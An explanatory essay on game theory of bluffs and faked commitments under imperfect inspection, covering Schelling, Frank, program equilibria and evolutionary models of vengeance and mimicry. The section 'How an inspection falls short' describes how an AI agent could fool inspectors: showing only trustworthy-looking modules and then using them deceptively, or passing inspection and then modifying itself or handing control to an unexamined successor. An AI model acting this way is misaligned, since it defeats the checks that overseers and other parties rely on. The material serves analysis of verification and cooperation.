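# Bluffing and Faked Commitments When an Opponent's Code Can Be Only Partly Inspected

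## Threats, commitments and what it means to inspect code in part

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, a commitment is a restriction that someone puts on their own later choices to influence what others do. The standard example is a general who burns the bridge behind his own army. His troops can no longer retreat, and an enemy who sees the bridge burning has to expect them to fight to the end.

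Many commitments are threats to retaliate. A person, state or program that is certain to retaliate, however much it would lose by doing so, may never have to, because nobody attacks it. Appearing certain to retaliate is therefore useful too, even if the appearance is false. A bluff, or faked commitment, is appearing committed to an action that one would not carry out.

A bluff's chance of success depends on how much the other side can check. People check each other's faces, contracts and reputations. A computer program could in principle read the whole of another's code before it acts, and theorists often assume that it does. Most real checks are partial inspections, which reveal something about an agent's program or disposition but can miss a fake. A better check doesn't always mean fewer bluffs, and a mediocre check can be worse than none.

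### A threat nobody believes

Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, use a small game to show the problem with a costly threat. Player 1 can share a sum of money, which gives her $7 and Player 2 $13, or grab. If she grabs, Player 2 can accept, which gives her $17 and him $3, or punish, which leaves both with nothing.

Player 2 would like to announce that he will punish Player 1 if she grabs. But once she has grabbed, punishing her would lose him three dollars and wouldn't undo the grab, so he accepts if he cares only about money. Player 1 can work this out in advance, so his announcement doesn't stop her from grabbing.

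An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In one equilibrium of this game, she grabs and he accepts. In another, she shares, and he would punish her if she grabbed. Given his strategy, she would lose by grabbing, and given hers, planning to punish doesn't hurt him because he never has to do it. But if she did grab, he would not carry out the threat. Game theorists therefore often also require each strategy to be the best one from every later point in the game, including points that play never reaches. They call an equilibrium that meets this requirement subgame perfect, and here only the one in which she grabs does.

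Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had made the point without a formal model. Carrying out a threat of this kind never benefits the party that made it, whether or not the other side has already acted. Being bound to carry it out can still be a benefit, because the threat can deter the other side, and a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. Schelling also concluded that the more certain it is that an act would bring retaliation, the less likely retaliation is to happen.

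### Tying one's own hands where others can see

Schelling illustrates binding oneself with the sale of a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. Saying that he won't go higher is useless, because the seller knows that he would. So he makes a legally enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. His claim that he won't go higher is now true, and he can prove it by showing the seller the agreement. Schelling's point is that it is easier to prove something true than something false, so a person who wants others to believe a convenient claim can benefit from making it true.

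Schelling saw two weaknesses in this device. If the seller does not know about the bet, it has no effect, and the buyer has given up his freedom for nothing. The seller may also offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, which would reopen the bargaining. A dishonest buyer could secretly arrange his own release beforehand, and the contract he shows the seller would look exactly like a binding one.

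States have the same trouble with loopholes. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling wrote that American deterrence overseas depends on visibly destroying options that the government might find too attractive in an emergency, and that when deterrence fails, it is usually because someone thought an option was still open. The same chapter retells a scene from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives walks the streets of London unmolested, carrying nitroglycerin in his jacket and keeping his hand on the trigger. He explains that the explosive alone would not protect him, and that he is safe because the police believe he would use it. Schelling allows that he may be a fanatic or a faker, but the police's belief is useful to him either way. A search could have found the nitroglycerin but could not have established whether he would detonate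 it.

### Anger, and people who only look angry

Unlike the buyer, who relied on a contract, the chemist relies on his character. A vindictive disposition is a settled tendency to punish whoever harms you, even when punishing them does you more harm than good. It looks like a defect if you judge each act separately. The economist Robert Frank opened his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* with a massacre from the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* describes the massacre as an act of needless revenge that brought revenge on the killers.

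The same tendency can be beneficial as a standing trait. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, built a model in which people acquire tastes because those tastes bind them to actions that will later seem unattractive. His best-known illustration is the blush. Blushing gives away a lie and embarrasses the liar, but being known as a blusher can be a great advantage where people need to trust each other. Frank's book extends this argument to anger. As Collins (2012) summarises it in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, others are less likely to cheat you if they know that you will get angry and attack them for it, however little sense that makes at the time.

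Dufwenberg and his co-authors put anger into their game in a form one can calculate with. After a grab, Player 2's utility is

his own money − θ × F × (Player 1's money),

where F is his frustration, meaning how far the best he can still get falls short of what he expected, and θ measures how strongly he wants to take it out on her. Suppose he expected her to share. He was counting on $13 and can now get at most $3, so F is 10. Accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to him and punishing is worth 0. He punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. Had he expected a grab all along, F would be 0 and he would take the $3 whatever his θ.

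So whether the same man with the same temper carries out the threat depends on what he expected, and a threat can become credible by being believed. If he announces that he will punish grabbing, and he knows she believes him, he expects her to share. If she grabs anyway, he is angry enough to do what he said. The experiment supports this reasonably well. When Dufwenberg and colleagues let some of the Player 2s send free-form messages, threats changed what players expected, raised the rate of costly punishment and deterred grabbing.

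Player 1 cannot learn θ from such a message, though, because a player with a θ of zero can type the same words. Imitators are players without a vindictive disposition who pass, or try to pass, for players who have one. Schelling had already listed pretended vengefulness among the ways to make a threat credible, remarking that the option is probably most available to the truly revengeful. In Collins's account, Frank answers that emotions are hard to fake. If anyone could copy them, people would stop relying on them as signals and the copying would bring no benefit.

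Collins is not quite convinced, and points to psychopaths, many of whom appear trustworthy. An experiment also gives reason for doubt. In *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, Reed and DeScioli (2017) describe an online game in which a proposer offers a split of one dollar and a responder either accepts it or destroys the whole pot. Before the offer, the responder sent a written demand and a short video of her face. When she demanded an implausible 70%, proposers offered more on average if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. Her expression made no difference when she demanded 50%, which people find believable anyway. Reed and DeScioli conclude that anger adds credibility where it is lacking, and the results fit that conclusion. But the responder was an actress trained to produce the expression, and the experimenters wrote her message. The study is therefore also evidence that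 a skilled imitator can benefit from faking anger, at least in a few seconds of video and with very small stakes.

Evidence from the prisoner's dilemma also suggests that a check that beats chance may be far from good enough to make faking unprofitable. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In *Altruists with Green Beards*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) found that people predict their partners' choices better than chance, yet selfish players earn more than conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect the other to. This finding concerns trustworthiness rather than vengeance.

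Frank expected imitators to persist without taking over. If everyone were honest, nobody would bother to check, so cheats would thrive. But the few honest people left when almost everyone cheated would work hard to find each other, and would benefit from doing so. The same pressures act on vengeful players and their imitators in an evolving population.

### Programs that read each other

A computer program seems a much clearer commitment than a temper, because its code fixes in advance what it will do and someone else can read that code. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, modelled this as a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program may read the other's text before it outputs an action. This set-up is usually called a program game.

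His main example is the prisoner's dilemma played once, where ordinary theory predicts that both players defect. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program will cooperate. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining copy defects. The player who switched then gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is less than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Neither player gains by changing only their own program, so the pair is an equilibrium.

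The same method works in many other games. Each player has a floor, the payoff they can still get when all the others play to minimize it. Tennenholtz proved that if the players can reach an outcome with independent strategies, and it gives each of them at least their floor, then some program equilibrium produces it. Each program compares the other programs' texts with its own. If they all match, it plays its part in the chosen outcome. If one player's text differs, it plays its part in holding that player to their floor, even when doing so lowers its own player's payoff. The code acts like a vindictive disposition, but in equilibrium no player triggers the punishment.

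All of this depends on a very strong form of inspection, in which a program reads its opponent's entire text and that text is the program that runs. The second condition holds automatically in Tennenholtz's set-up, because one shared computer stores the submitted programs as files, compares them and then executes those same files. A small gap remains even there, because the computer need not be what carries out the actions the programs select. Tennenholtz assumes that someone does.

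The exact-copy rule also works only because the program does not have to understand its opponent's code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes the resulting equilibria as extremely fragile: if someone in another community writes the same program slightly differently, the two versions defect on each other, even though both programmers wanted the same thing. A more tolerant program has to work out what unfamiliar code will do. It can look for a mathematical proof about the code's behaviour, which may be difficult or impossible when the opponent is, for example, a large neural network. Or it can use simulation, which means running or analysing the other program beforehand. Unlike a check for an exact copy, both methods can go wrong.

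### How an inspection falls short

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that advanced AI agents probably won't be able to read each other in Tennenholtz's sense. Agents trained in large, complex environments may be as messy and opaque as brains. They would also differ from one another more than humans do, and would lack the long shared history that helps people judge each other. An agent would then have to infer what it could from another's origins, its record and small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

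Evidence of that sort is noisy. The detection rate is the probability that an inspection exposes a faked commitment, and for inferences like these it will be strictly between zero and one. A real commitment can also fail the inspection.

Inspection costs something, too. One remedy that the essay considers is a common arbitrator with far more computing power than any of the agents it examines, and one objection is that the gains from the agreements it makes possible might not cover the expense. Threats have a special difficulty here. Two parties to a trade may both be willing to pay for verification, but the target of a threat has little reason to sit through a costly procedure whose only result is to establish that the threat is real. A kidnapper can hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract that obliges him to kill the hostages. The essay makes an exception for crude automatic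 devices, which outsiders can understand at a glance. Its example is the Soviet system, presumably built during the Cold War, that could trigger nuclear retaliation from sensor readings alone. (Soviet planners then weakened the effect by telling outsiders very little about it.)

An inspection can have limited coverage even when all the code is visible. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program for the prisoner's dilemma that searches for a proof that its opponent will defect. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. They set it against a program that always defects and whose code is fully visible. If the search covers only proofs of up to ten characters, it finds nothing, because no interesting proof is that short, and the checking program cooperates and loses. If the search covers a billion characters, or about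 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. Critch and colleagues also describe the opposite rule, which defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation. Nobody can exploit that program, but with a short search it will defect against an opponent that always cooperates. So when a search ends without finding a proof, the outcome depends on what the checker does by default.

Testing behaviour has the same limit. A reader commenting on the Center on Long-Term Risk essay proposes that two neural networks that cannot interpret each other should run each other through invented scenarios, including some that offer a chance to betray. Each would learn only how the other behaves in the scenarios it thought of. A program whose view of its opponent is restricted from the outset is in a similar position.

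An agent may also be able to choose which evidence an inspector sees. If it is made of separate modules, it could show the inspector those that look trustworthy, then use them deceptively. It could also change something relevant in its surroundings before rebuilding itself to be perfectly legible, and ruling this out would take an inspector considerable effort. In both cases, everything the inspector sees may be authentic. Game theorists use the term "verifiable disclosure" for situations where a party can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Such a party can still deceive by withholding evidence, as the house buyer could by keeping the release from his bet private.

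Finally, the code on display may not be the code that runs. Tennenholtz's shared computer rules this out by design. Without such a computer, an agent can pass an inspection and then modify itself, or hand the decision to an unexamined successor. Another comment on the essay suggests that an agent might commit to using one network, for instance through a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. That would solve the problem in some situations, provided the record controls which network acts.

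### A constructed example

The following example uses invented numbers to show how partial inspection affects bluffing. It includes only noise and cost.

A quarter of defenders retaliate when attacked. The rest do not, but they can fake the commitment, which lowers their payoff by 1. A defender gets 10 if the challenger leaves him alone. If the challenger attacks, a non-retaliator gets 0 and a real retaliator gets −3, because retaliating lowers his payoff. The challenger gains 4 by attacking a non-retaliator, loses 6 by attacking a retaliator and gets 0 if it holds back. Before deciding, it inspects every defender who claims to be committed. The inspection exposes a fake with probability d, the detection rate, and never flags a real commitment as fake. The challenger attacks every defender it exposes. It also attacks those who claim nothing, since a real retaliator has no reason to keep quiet.

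The remaining defenders claim a commitment and pass inspection. Let p be the chance that such a defender is really committed. Attacking him earns the challenger 4(1 − p) − 6p on average, which is zero when p = 0.4. The challenger should therefore attack when p is below 0.4 and hold back when it is above.

To find p the challenger has to update its beliefs on the signal it has received. Picture 200 defenders, 50 of them real and 150 not. If there is no inspection and all 150 bluff, a claim carries no information: 50 of the 200 claimants are real, which is the quarter the challenger started from. If only 75 bluff, then 50 of 125 claimants are real, and p is 0.4. In general, when non-retaliators bluff with probability b, a share b(1 − d) of them pass, and Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

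p = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × b(1 − d)).

When the detection rate is below 0.5, there is no equilibrium in which every non-retaliator bluffs or in which none does. If they all bluffed, p would be under 0.4, so the challenger would attack everyone who passed, and bluffers would lose 1 for nothing. If none bluffed, every claim would be genuine and the challenger would respect them all, so a non-retaliator could give up 1 to fake a commitment and gain 10 more than half the time. That leaves a mixed equilibrium, in which some player chooses at random between actions with equal expected payoffs, and in this case both sides do.

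For the challenger to be willing to randomise, p has to be exactly 0.4. That requires b(1 − d) = 0.5, so non-retaliators bluff with probability

b = 0.5 / (1 − d).

For the non-retaliators to be willing to randomise, a bluff has to return exactly its cost. If the challenger leaves alone a defender who passes with probability q, a bluff brings in 10 × (1 − d) × q, and setting this equal to 1 gives

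q = 1 / (10(1 − d)).

Under the first formula, better inspection produces more bluffing. Without inspection, half the non-retaliators bluff, and as d approaches 0.5 nearly all of them do. Among the 200 defenders, 75 fakes go through without inspection. At d = 0.4, 125 defenders bluff and inspection catches 50, so 75 fakes still go through. As d rises, the challenger respects a pass somewhat more often, which makes an undetected bluff more valuable, and enough additional defenders bluff to offset the whole improvement in detection.

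The challenger gains nothing from better detection in this range, where its payoff is always 1.5. It is indifferent between attacking and not attacking the defenders who pass inspection, so it would do equally well by attacking everybody. Attacking everybody earns 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, whatever the inspection finds.

The outcome changes abruptly when d rises above 0.5. Even if every non-retaliator bluffs, enough of them fail inspection for p to exceed 0.4, so the challenger leaves alone everyone who passes. A bluff is then worth 10(1 − d) − 1, which is positive until d reaches 0.9, so all non-retaliators bluff when d is between 0.5 and 0.9. The challenger earns 4 from each one it exposes, or 3d on average. Above 0.9, a bluff has a negative expected payoff, so non-retaliators stop bluffing. The challenger can then tell the two kinds of defender apart by who makes a claim, and its payoff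 is 3.

Now charge the challenger 0.3 for the inspection, and suppose that it cannot decline.

| Detection rate | Non-retaliators who bluff | Passers left alone | Challenger, before fee | Challenger, after fee | Real retaliator | Non-retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 50% | 10% | 1.5 | 1.5 (no fee) | −1.7 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 13% | 1.5 | 1.2 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 83% | 17% | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
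| 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 1.8 | 1.5 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 2.4 | 2.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 10 | 0 |

The challenger gets 1.5 with no inspection and 2.7 with full inspection, but only 1.2 with an inspection that catches up to half of all fakes. It doesn't break even until the detection rate reaches 0.6. A challenger that could refuse such an inspection would do so. If the challenger can choose whether to pay for a check, that choice is also a move in the game.

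Only the challenger loses. Non-retaliators get 0 with or without an inspection of this quality, and they do best, at nearly 4, when the detection rate is just above one half. Real retaliators gain throughout the range because the challenger attacks them less often. Their payoff rises from −1.7 with no inspection towards −0.4 as d approaches 0.5. Averaged over all defenders, this gain comes to 0.325, slightly more than the fee, so near the top of the range the two sides together gain slightly. At a detection rate of 0.25, the retaliators' gain is only about 0.11 per defender, less than the 0.3 fee.

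## Vengeful players and their imitators in a trust game

In the constructed example, real retaliators were a fixed quarter of defenders, but in a real population their share could change. If they earn more than other people, they will be copied or leave more descendants, and their share will grow until something stops it. Friedman and Singh (2009), in *Equilibrium vengeance*, worked out where this process ends when people can recognise a vengeful person only imperfectly.

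The survival of vengefulness is a puzzle because revenge leaves the avenger worse off. People with slightly milder tempers should do slightly better in every generation, until vengefulness dies out. Frank's answer is that a known temper deters cheats, but this works only to the extent that others can recognise the temper.

### The price of revenge

The game has two players, a truster and her partner. The truster can walk away, which leaves both with 0. If she trusts the partner, he can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives him 2 and her −1. A partner who cares only about his own payoff will cheat. The truster foresees this and walks away, so each of them gets 0 instead of 1.

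Friedman and Singh then let the truster hit back. If the partner cheats, she can do him any amount of harm h, at a cost to herself of c per unit. A vengeful truster enjoys this, and chooses h to maximise

her own payoff + v × ln h,

where v is her vengefulness. Each extra unit of harm pleases her less than the last, so she continues until the extra pleasure, v/h, has fallen to the extra cost, c. That happens at h = v/c, and the revenge costs her v in total.

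Her pleasure in revenge influences what she does, but only material payoffs determine which types spread. After she takes revenge, her material payoff is −1 − v and his is 2 − v/c.

A partner who can see v compares the 2 − v/c he would get by cheating with the 1 he would get by cooperating. If v is greater than c, he does better by cooperating, so she can safely trust him, both get 1, and she never has to take revenge. If v is less than c, he would cheat, so she walks away. If she ends up depending on him by accident, he cheats, and her revenge lowers her own payoff without having deterred him. A little vengefulness, with v above 0 but below c, is therefore worse for her than none.

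Friedman and Singh add two kinds of error. With probability a, the partner misreads the truster, mistaking a vengeful one for a mild one or the reverse. With probability e, a player does the opposite of what they intended. For example, a truster who meant to stay at home might twist her ankle and have to rely on a stranger, or a partner who meant to cooperate might oversleep. Without these errors, a vengeful truster would never have to carry out her threat if everyone believed her, so being vengeful would not lower her payoff.

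They also argue that evolution leaves only two types of truster, a mild type with v = 0 and a vengeful type with some v above c. In their numerical example, c is 0.5 and the vengeful type has v = 2. When a partner cheats a vengeful truster, she spends 2 to do him 4 units of harm, which leaves her with −3 and him with −2. The misperception rate a is 0.1 and the mistake rate e is 0.05.

### What each type earns

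If the partner thinks the truster is vengeful with probability P, his expected payoff is 2 − 4P from cheating and 1 from cooperating, so he cheats when P is below one quarter. He can estimate P from how she looks, how common vengeful people are, and the fact that she chose to trust him, which a mild person might not have dared to do.

Suppose 100 people in 1,000 are vengeful. Vengeful people try to trust, and mild people try to walk away. Then 95 vengeful people trust, along with 45 mild people who do so by mistake. About 50 of these 140 trusters look mild, and only 9.5 of those (19%) are vengeful. That is below a quarter, so partners cheat the trusters who look mild. Nearly all the trusters who look vengeful are vengeful, so partners cooperate with them. Each type is then right to behave as it does, and the types separate. With Friedman and Singh's numbers, this pattern is an equilibrium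 as long as vengeful people make up between 0.2% and 13.6% of those choosing whether to trust.

In this equilibrium, a partner cheats a vengeful truster 14% of the time, either because he misreads her or because he makes a mistake. She gets 1 if he cooperates and −3 if he cheats, and she succeeds in trusting 95% of the time, so she earns an average of 0.95 × (1 − 4 × 0.14) = 0.418. A mild player trusts only by accident, 5% of the time, and partners then cheat her 86% of the time. She gets 1 if her partner cooperates and −1 if he cheats, so she earns an average of 0.05 × (1 − 2 × 0.86) = −0.036.

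The vengeful type does much better, so its share grows. Once that share passes 13.6%, mild-looking trusters include so many vengeful people that partners no longer gain by cheating them, provided mild people still walk away. But if partners stop cheating mild-looking trusters, mild people have good reason to start trusting. This leads to a mixed equilibrium in which some mild players in effect bluff, trusting as if they could retaliate. Bluffing is safer when more trusters are vengeful, so more mild players do it. By Friedman and Singh's formula, about 6% of mild players bluff when a quarter of trusters are vengeful, about 30% when half are, and all of them when three quarters are.

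Above 75%, partners cooperate with everyone, because even a truster who looks mild is too likely to be vengeful. Both types are then cheated only when a partner makes a mistake. The vengeful type earns 0.95 × (1 − 4 × 0.05) = 0.760 and the mild type earns 0.95 × (1 − 2 × 0.05) = 0.855. The difference is what the vengeful type loses on average by taking revenge on people who cheated by accident. Mild players get the same protection without that loss, so their share grows.

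| Vengeful share of trusters | What partners try to do | Vengeful type earns | Mild type earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.6% | Cheat everyone | −0.140 | −0.045 |
| 0.2% to 13.6% | Cheat those who look mild | 0.418 | −0.036 |
| Above 75% | Cooperate with everyone | 0.760 | 0.855 |

Between 0.2% and 3.6%, partners may follow either of two patterns. In one, they cheat everyone, so vengeful players do worse than mild ones and start to disappear. A population with very few vengeful players can therefore stay that way, even though each of them would do well if partners looked.

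### The balance at 75%

Since the vengeful type gains ground below 75% and loses it above, 75% is where the two could coexist. The figure comes from the partner's decision. Take 1,000 people who all try to trust, 750 of them vengeful and 250 mild. A tenth of the vengeful ones look mild, which is 75 people, and so do nine tenths of the mild ones, which is 225. One quarter of the 300 mild-looking people are therefore vengeful, and at one quarter the partner does equally well by cheating or cooperating. (Mistakes remove 5% from both groups and leave the proportion unchanged.)

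An indifferent partner is willing to act on looks some of the time and ignore them otherwise. Suppose he acts on them with probability q. He then cheats a mild truster with probability 0.05 + 0.81q and a vengeful one with probability 0.05 + 0.09q. When she trusts, a mild player earns

1 − 2 × (0.05 + 0.81q) = 0.9 − 1.62q,

and a vengeful player earns

1 − 4 × (0.05 + 0.09q) = 0.8 − 0.36q.

These are equal when q = 0.1/1.26, or about 0.08. Both types then earn about 0.733, allowing for the 5% of occasions when a truster walks away by mistake. (Friedman and Singh do not report these values, which are calculated here from their formulas with v fixed at 2 and a at 0.1.) If partners act on what they see about one time in twelve, that is enough to stop the mild type from spreading further.

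The partner's payoffs fix the share of mild players, because that share has to leave him indifferent, while the trusters' payoffs fix how often he acts on looks. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, found the same crossed pattern in a more general model of people who pass themselves off as members of another group. His examples include a minor with a fake driving licence and a Tutsi posing as a Hutu during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. An official can pay to investigate anyone who claims to belong. Investigating is worthwhile if the share of impostors among the claimants is greater than

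cost of a check / (loss from missing an impostor × chance that a check catches one).

If a check lowers the officials' payoff by 1, a missed impostor lowers it by 40, and half of all checks on impostors succeed, the threshold is 5%. When officials check some claimants and not others, the share of impostors must be exactly 5%, however much impostors stand to gain. Raising the stakes for both sides then makes imposture rarer, because officials become more willing to check. Fearon suggests this may help explain why attempts to pass seem surprisingly rare in genocides.

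But if the checks are mediocre and the stakes are high enough, so many impostors will risk detection that officials check everybody. Checking can't increase beyond that, so higher stakes increase imposture again.

### How vengeful, and how recognisable

So far v has been fixed at 2, but temper can evolve too. A more vengeful truster is easier to recognise, so partners cheat her less often, but each act of revenge costs her more. Friedman and Singh assume that the misperception rate is

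a = 0.5 × exp(−k × v²),

where k measures how precisely people perceive each other. Partners can only guess when v is close to zero, and they hardly ever misjudge someone who is extremely vengeful.

Friedman and Singh look for states in which everyone plays as well as they can given their beliefs, the beliefs follow Bayes's rule, all surviving types earn the same, and no newcomer with a different level of vengefulness could earn more. They find two. In the first, nobody is vengeful, partners always try to cheat, trusters try to walk away, and nobody gains anything except in the rare cases when both players make a mistake. This state is possible at any costs and error rates. In the second, vengeful and mild trusters coexist as they do at the 75% balance, and both sides gain from trust. This state is possible only if the error rate is below about 23% when k is 0.5, or about 13% when k is 0.1.

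The next table shows this second state at three levels of precision. The values are calculated from Friedman and Singh's formulas, with c = 0.5 and e = 0.05.

| Precision k | Vengefulness v | Misperception rate | Vengeful share | Partners act on looks | Trusters earn | Partners earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 7% | 64% | 17% | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 11% | 65% | 12% | 0.67 | 0.83 |
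| 0.5 | 1.4 | 19% | 71% | 8% | 0.75 | 0.90 |

In this model, people misread each other more often as their perception becomes more precise. Trusters no longer need to be as vengeful to stand out, and their milder tempers are harder to distinguish from no temper at all. This causes more errors than the added precision prevents. A higher error rate therefore does not mean that people have become worse judges of character.

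In the constructed example, defenders responded to better detection by bluffing more, and over a wide range the challenger gained nothing. In the trust game, trusters also respond to better detection, but both sides benefit because revenge does less damage when somebody cheats by accident.

The result depends on how quickly vengefulness becomes visible. If misperception falls slowly as v rises, as in 1/(2 + kv), the state with vengeance and trust doesn't exist at any precision. Even with the original formula, it disappears when k is above about 0.61, because the candidate level of vengefulness no longer maximises the truster's payoff. Friedman and Singh leave open whether a population would settle into this state, though in their simulations, populations that started nearby approached it on average over time.

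### Monarchs and Viceroys

The formula for a contains a strong assumption, which is that how vengeful you look depends only on how vengeful you are. A truster with v = 0 who could look like one with v = 2 would break the link. At the 75% balance, she would earn about 0.84 when everyone else earned 0.73. If vengeful people were rare and partners relied on looks, she would earn 0.68, compared with 0.42 for the people she was imitating and slightly less than zero for mild people who looked mild. (These too are calculations from the 2009 formulas.)

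Friedman and Singh (2004), in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, had already named this the Viceroy problem, after a butterfly that mimics the Monarch. Monarchs feed on toxic milkweed and taste foul, and their bright markings warn birds to leave them alone. The Viceroy, an unrelated species, has evolved almost the same markings. In the 2004 account, it benefits from the Monarch's reputation without the burden of a toxic diet.

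Viceroys do well while they are scarce. Once they are common, a hungry bird may as well bite any butterfly with those markings and spit out the ones that taste bad. If Monarchs can survive being spat out, the two species can coexist, with birds testing some of them. If they can't, Friedman and Singh suggest that Monarchs may migrate ahead of their imitators, which keeps Viceroys relatively scarce wherever the two meet, or that Viceroys may become unpalatable themselves, which turns the bluff into a real threat. They consider the field evidence inconclusive on all three possibilities.

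For people, the 2004 paper relies on small groups. Members who deal with each other repeatedly and gossip soon learn who really retaliates, so a fake doesn't last. Small groups also help to explain how vengefulness could get started, given that a little of it is worse than none in a single encounter. Suppose that the two players expect to swap roles from time to time, that she will treat him as he treats her, and that he values the next encounter at a fraction δ of the present one. He cooperates if

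δ > (c − v)/(2c − v).

Without vengefulness, a partner cooperates only if δ is above one half. When v is half of c, one third is enough, so even mild vengefulness leads some additional partners to cooperate.

The problem is harder with strangers, who may know a person's group and its reputation but not her own temper. Each member would like to benefit from the group's fierce reputation without taking revenge herself, but if all did so, the reputation would collapse. Friedman and Singh suggest that groups prevent this by tying status to how closely members follow the group's norm of revenge, since status brings better marriage partners, home sites and land.

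They list several defences against imitators from outside the group. One is a signal that is harder for an imitator to give than for a genuine member, such as tattoos too painful for anyone who isn't tough. A group could also keep changing its markers as others copy them, or punish the copiers, as high castes in Indian villages punished lower castes for adopting their dress. None of these defences is available in a large population of strangers without groups, and the 2009 paper leaves the Viceroy problem open for that case.

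### When the ability to deceive has a cost

A Viceroy's disguise has no cost. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) instead examines what happens if deceiving others requires a costly ability, which evolves along with people's preferences. The model covers symmetric games in general, not revenge specifically.

Each person has a set of preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication. The lowest level carries no penalty, and higher levels carry larger penalties. When two people of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If she succeeds, she sees his preferences and can make him believe anything about what she will do. If she fails, or if the two are at the same level, each sees the other's preferences and there is no deception. Heller and Mohlin deliberately chose this very powerful kind of deception to give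 deceivers every advantage.

Now suppose that everyone is at the lowest level and plays the efficient outcome, the one with the highest total payoff, which gives each person w. A newcomer pays K for an ability that deceives these people with probability s. Each successful deception lets her exploit her partner and gain an additional g. On average she earns

w + s × g − K,

which is no more than w as long as g ≤ K/s. Heller and Mohlin call the lowest value of K/s over all levels the effective cost of deception. They prove that an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from deviating does not exceed this cost, provided the game includes some way to punish an opponent.

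For example, suppose that cheating a cooperator brings 1, and that the ability to deceive lowers a player's payoff by 0.3 and works a quarter of the time. Deceivers then give up 1.2 for each successful deception, which is more than they gain, so cooperation survives. If the ability worked 40% of the time, they would give up only 0.75 for each success and would invade. Imitators can therefore fail to spread even when deceiving people is fairly easy, if the ability lowers their payoff enough.

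The cooperators in this stable state prefer to punish anyone who isn't going to cooperate. They can see that an openly selfish newcomer is one of these people, so they punish her. Those who stay at the lowest level don't need to get better at detecting deceivers, because the burden of deception keeps deceivers out.

If deception takes too little effort, almost no game of this kind has a stable state. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population then cycles endlessly. Nearly everyone would be naive and cooperative for a while, then sophisticated deceivers would spread and make the outcome worse, and eventually naive players would return.

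This answer to the Viceroy problem has a serious limitation, because it assumes that people who are not being deceived see each other's preferences perfectly. Heller and Mohlin also found that if an undeceived person sees the other's preferences only with some probability below one, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is never stable, however much deception burdens the deceiver.

Partial observation can also make mutual defection unstable. In *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, Tu and Juang (2018) study players who come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers. In one of their examples, a prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is stable if players cannot see each other's preferences, but unstable if there is any chance that they can. The two models differ, so their results don't combine into one theorem, but they suggest that a population under partial observation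 can lack both the stable cooperation possible with full observation and the stable defection that occurs with no observation. Such a population does not necessarily do worse on average than one that always defects, though its behavior is less predictable.

### Can people see who will punish?

In *Predictably Angry*, van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014) tested how well real people recognise a vengeful stranger. They used an ultimatum game, as Reed and DeScioli did, and photographed and filmed 131 responders in Tilburg before telling them anything about the game. Each proposer then chose between keeping €7 of €9, which left the responder €2, and keeping €4. Of the 69 responders who received the low offer, 20 rejected it, giving up €2 to cost the proposer €7.

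The researchers then showed 304 observers in Amsterdam pairs of these people, one who had rejected the low offer and one who had accepted it. Observers could earn €5 for a correct answer. Those who saw photographs picked the rejecter 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference is small but too consistent to be chance. The journal version, *Predictably angry* (2018), describes it as 10% better than random guessing, which means about 55% correct, not 60%.

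Observers who watched silent video clips did worse, at 51.7%, which is not reliably different from guessing. Some clips showed responders acting out anger on request. Facial-expression software rated accepters and rejecters as about equally angry when they were acting. The extra material may have given observers more irrelevant cues.

Observers did better when the rejecter was in the top quarter for anger at a low offer, choosing correctly from photographs about 62% of the time. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also identified 20 responders with "fake angry buttons", people whose faces suggested anger but who accepted the €2. When one of these appeared beside an angry rejecter, observers picked the rejecter 58.5% of the time from photographs and 53.4% from video. So they could tell real punishers from natural imitators, but only slightly more often than chance.

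Those finer results are less certain than the overall one. The software captured only 25 people's reactions to a low offer. The researchers estimated the anger of the other 44 mainly from facial asymmetry, which correlated with anger among the 25. According to the 2014 paper, always choosing the more asymmetric face would have identified the rejecter in 69% of cases, so observers were missing a useful cue. With only 20 rejecters, that figure could easily be lower in another sample.

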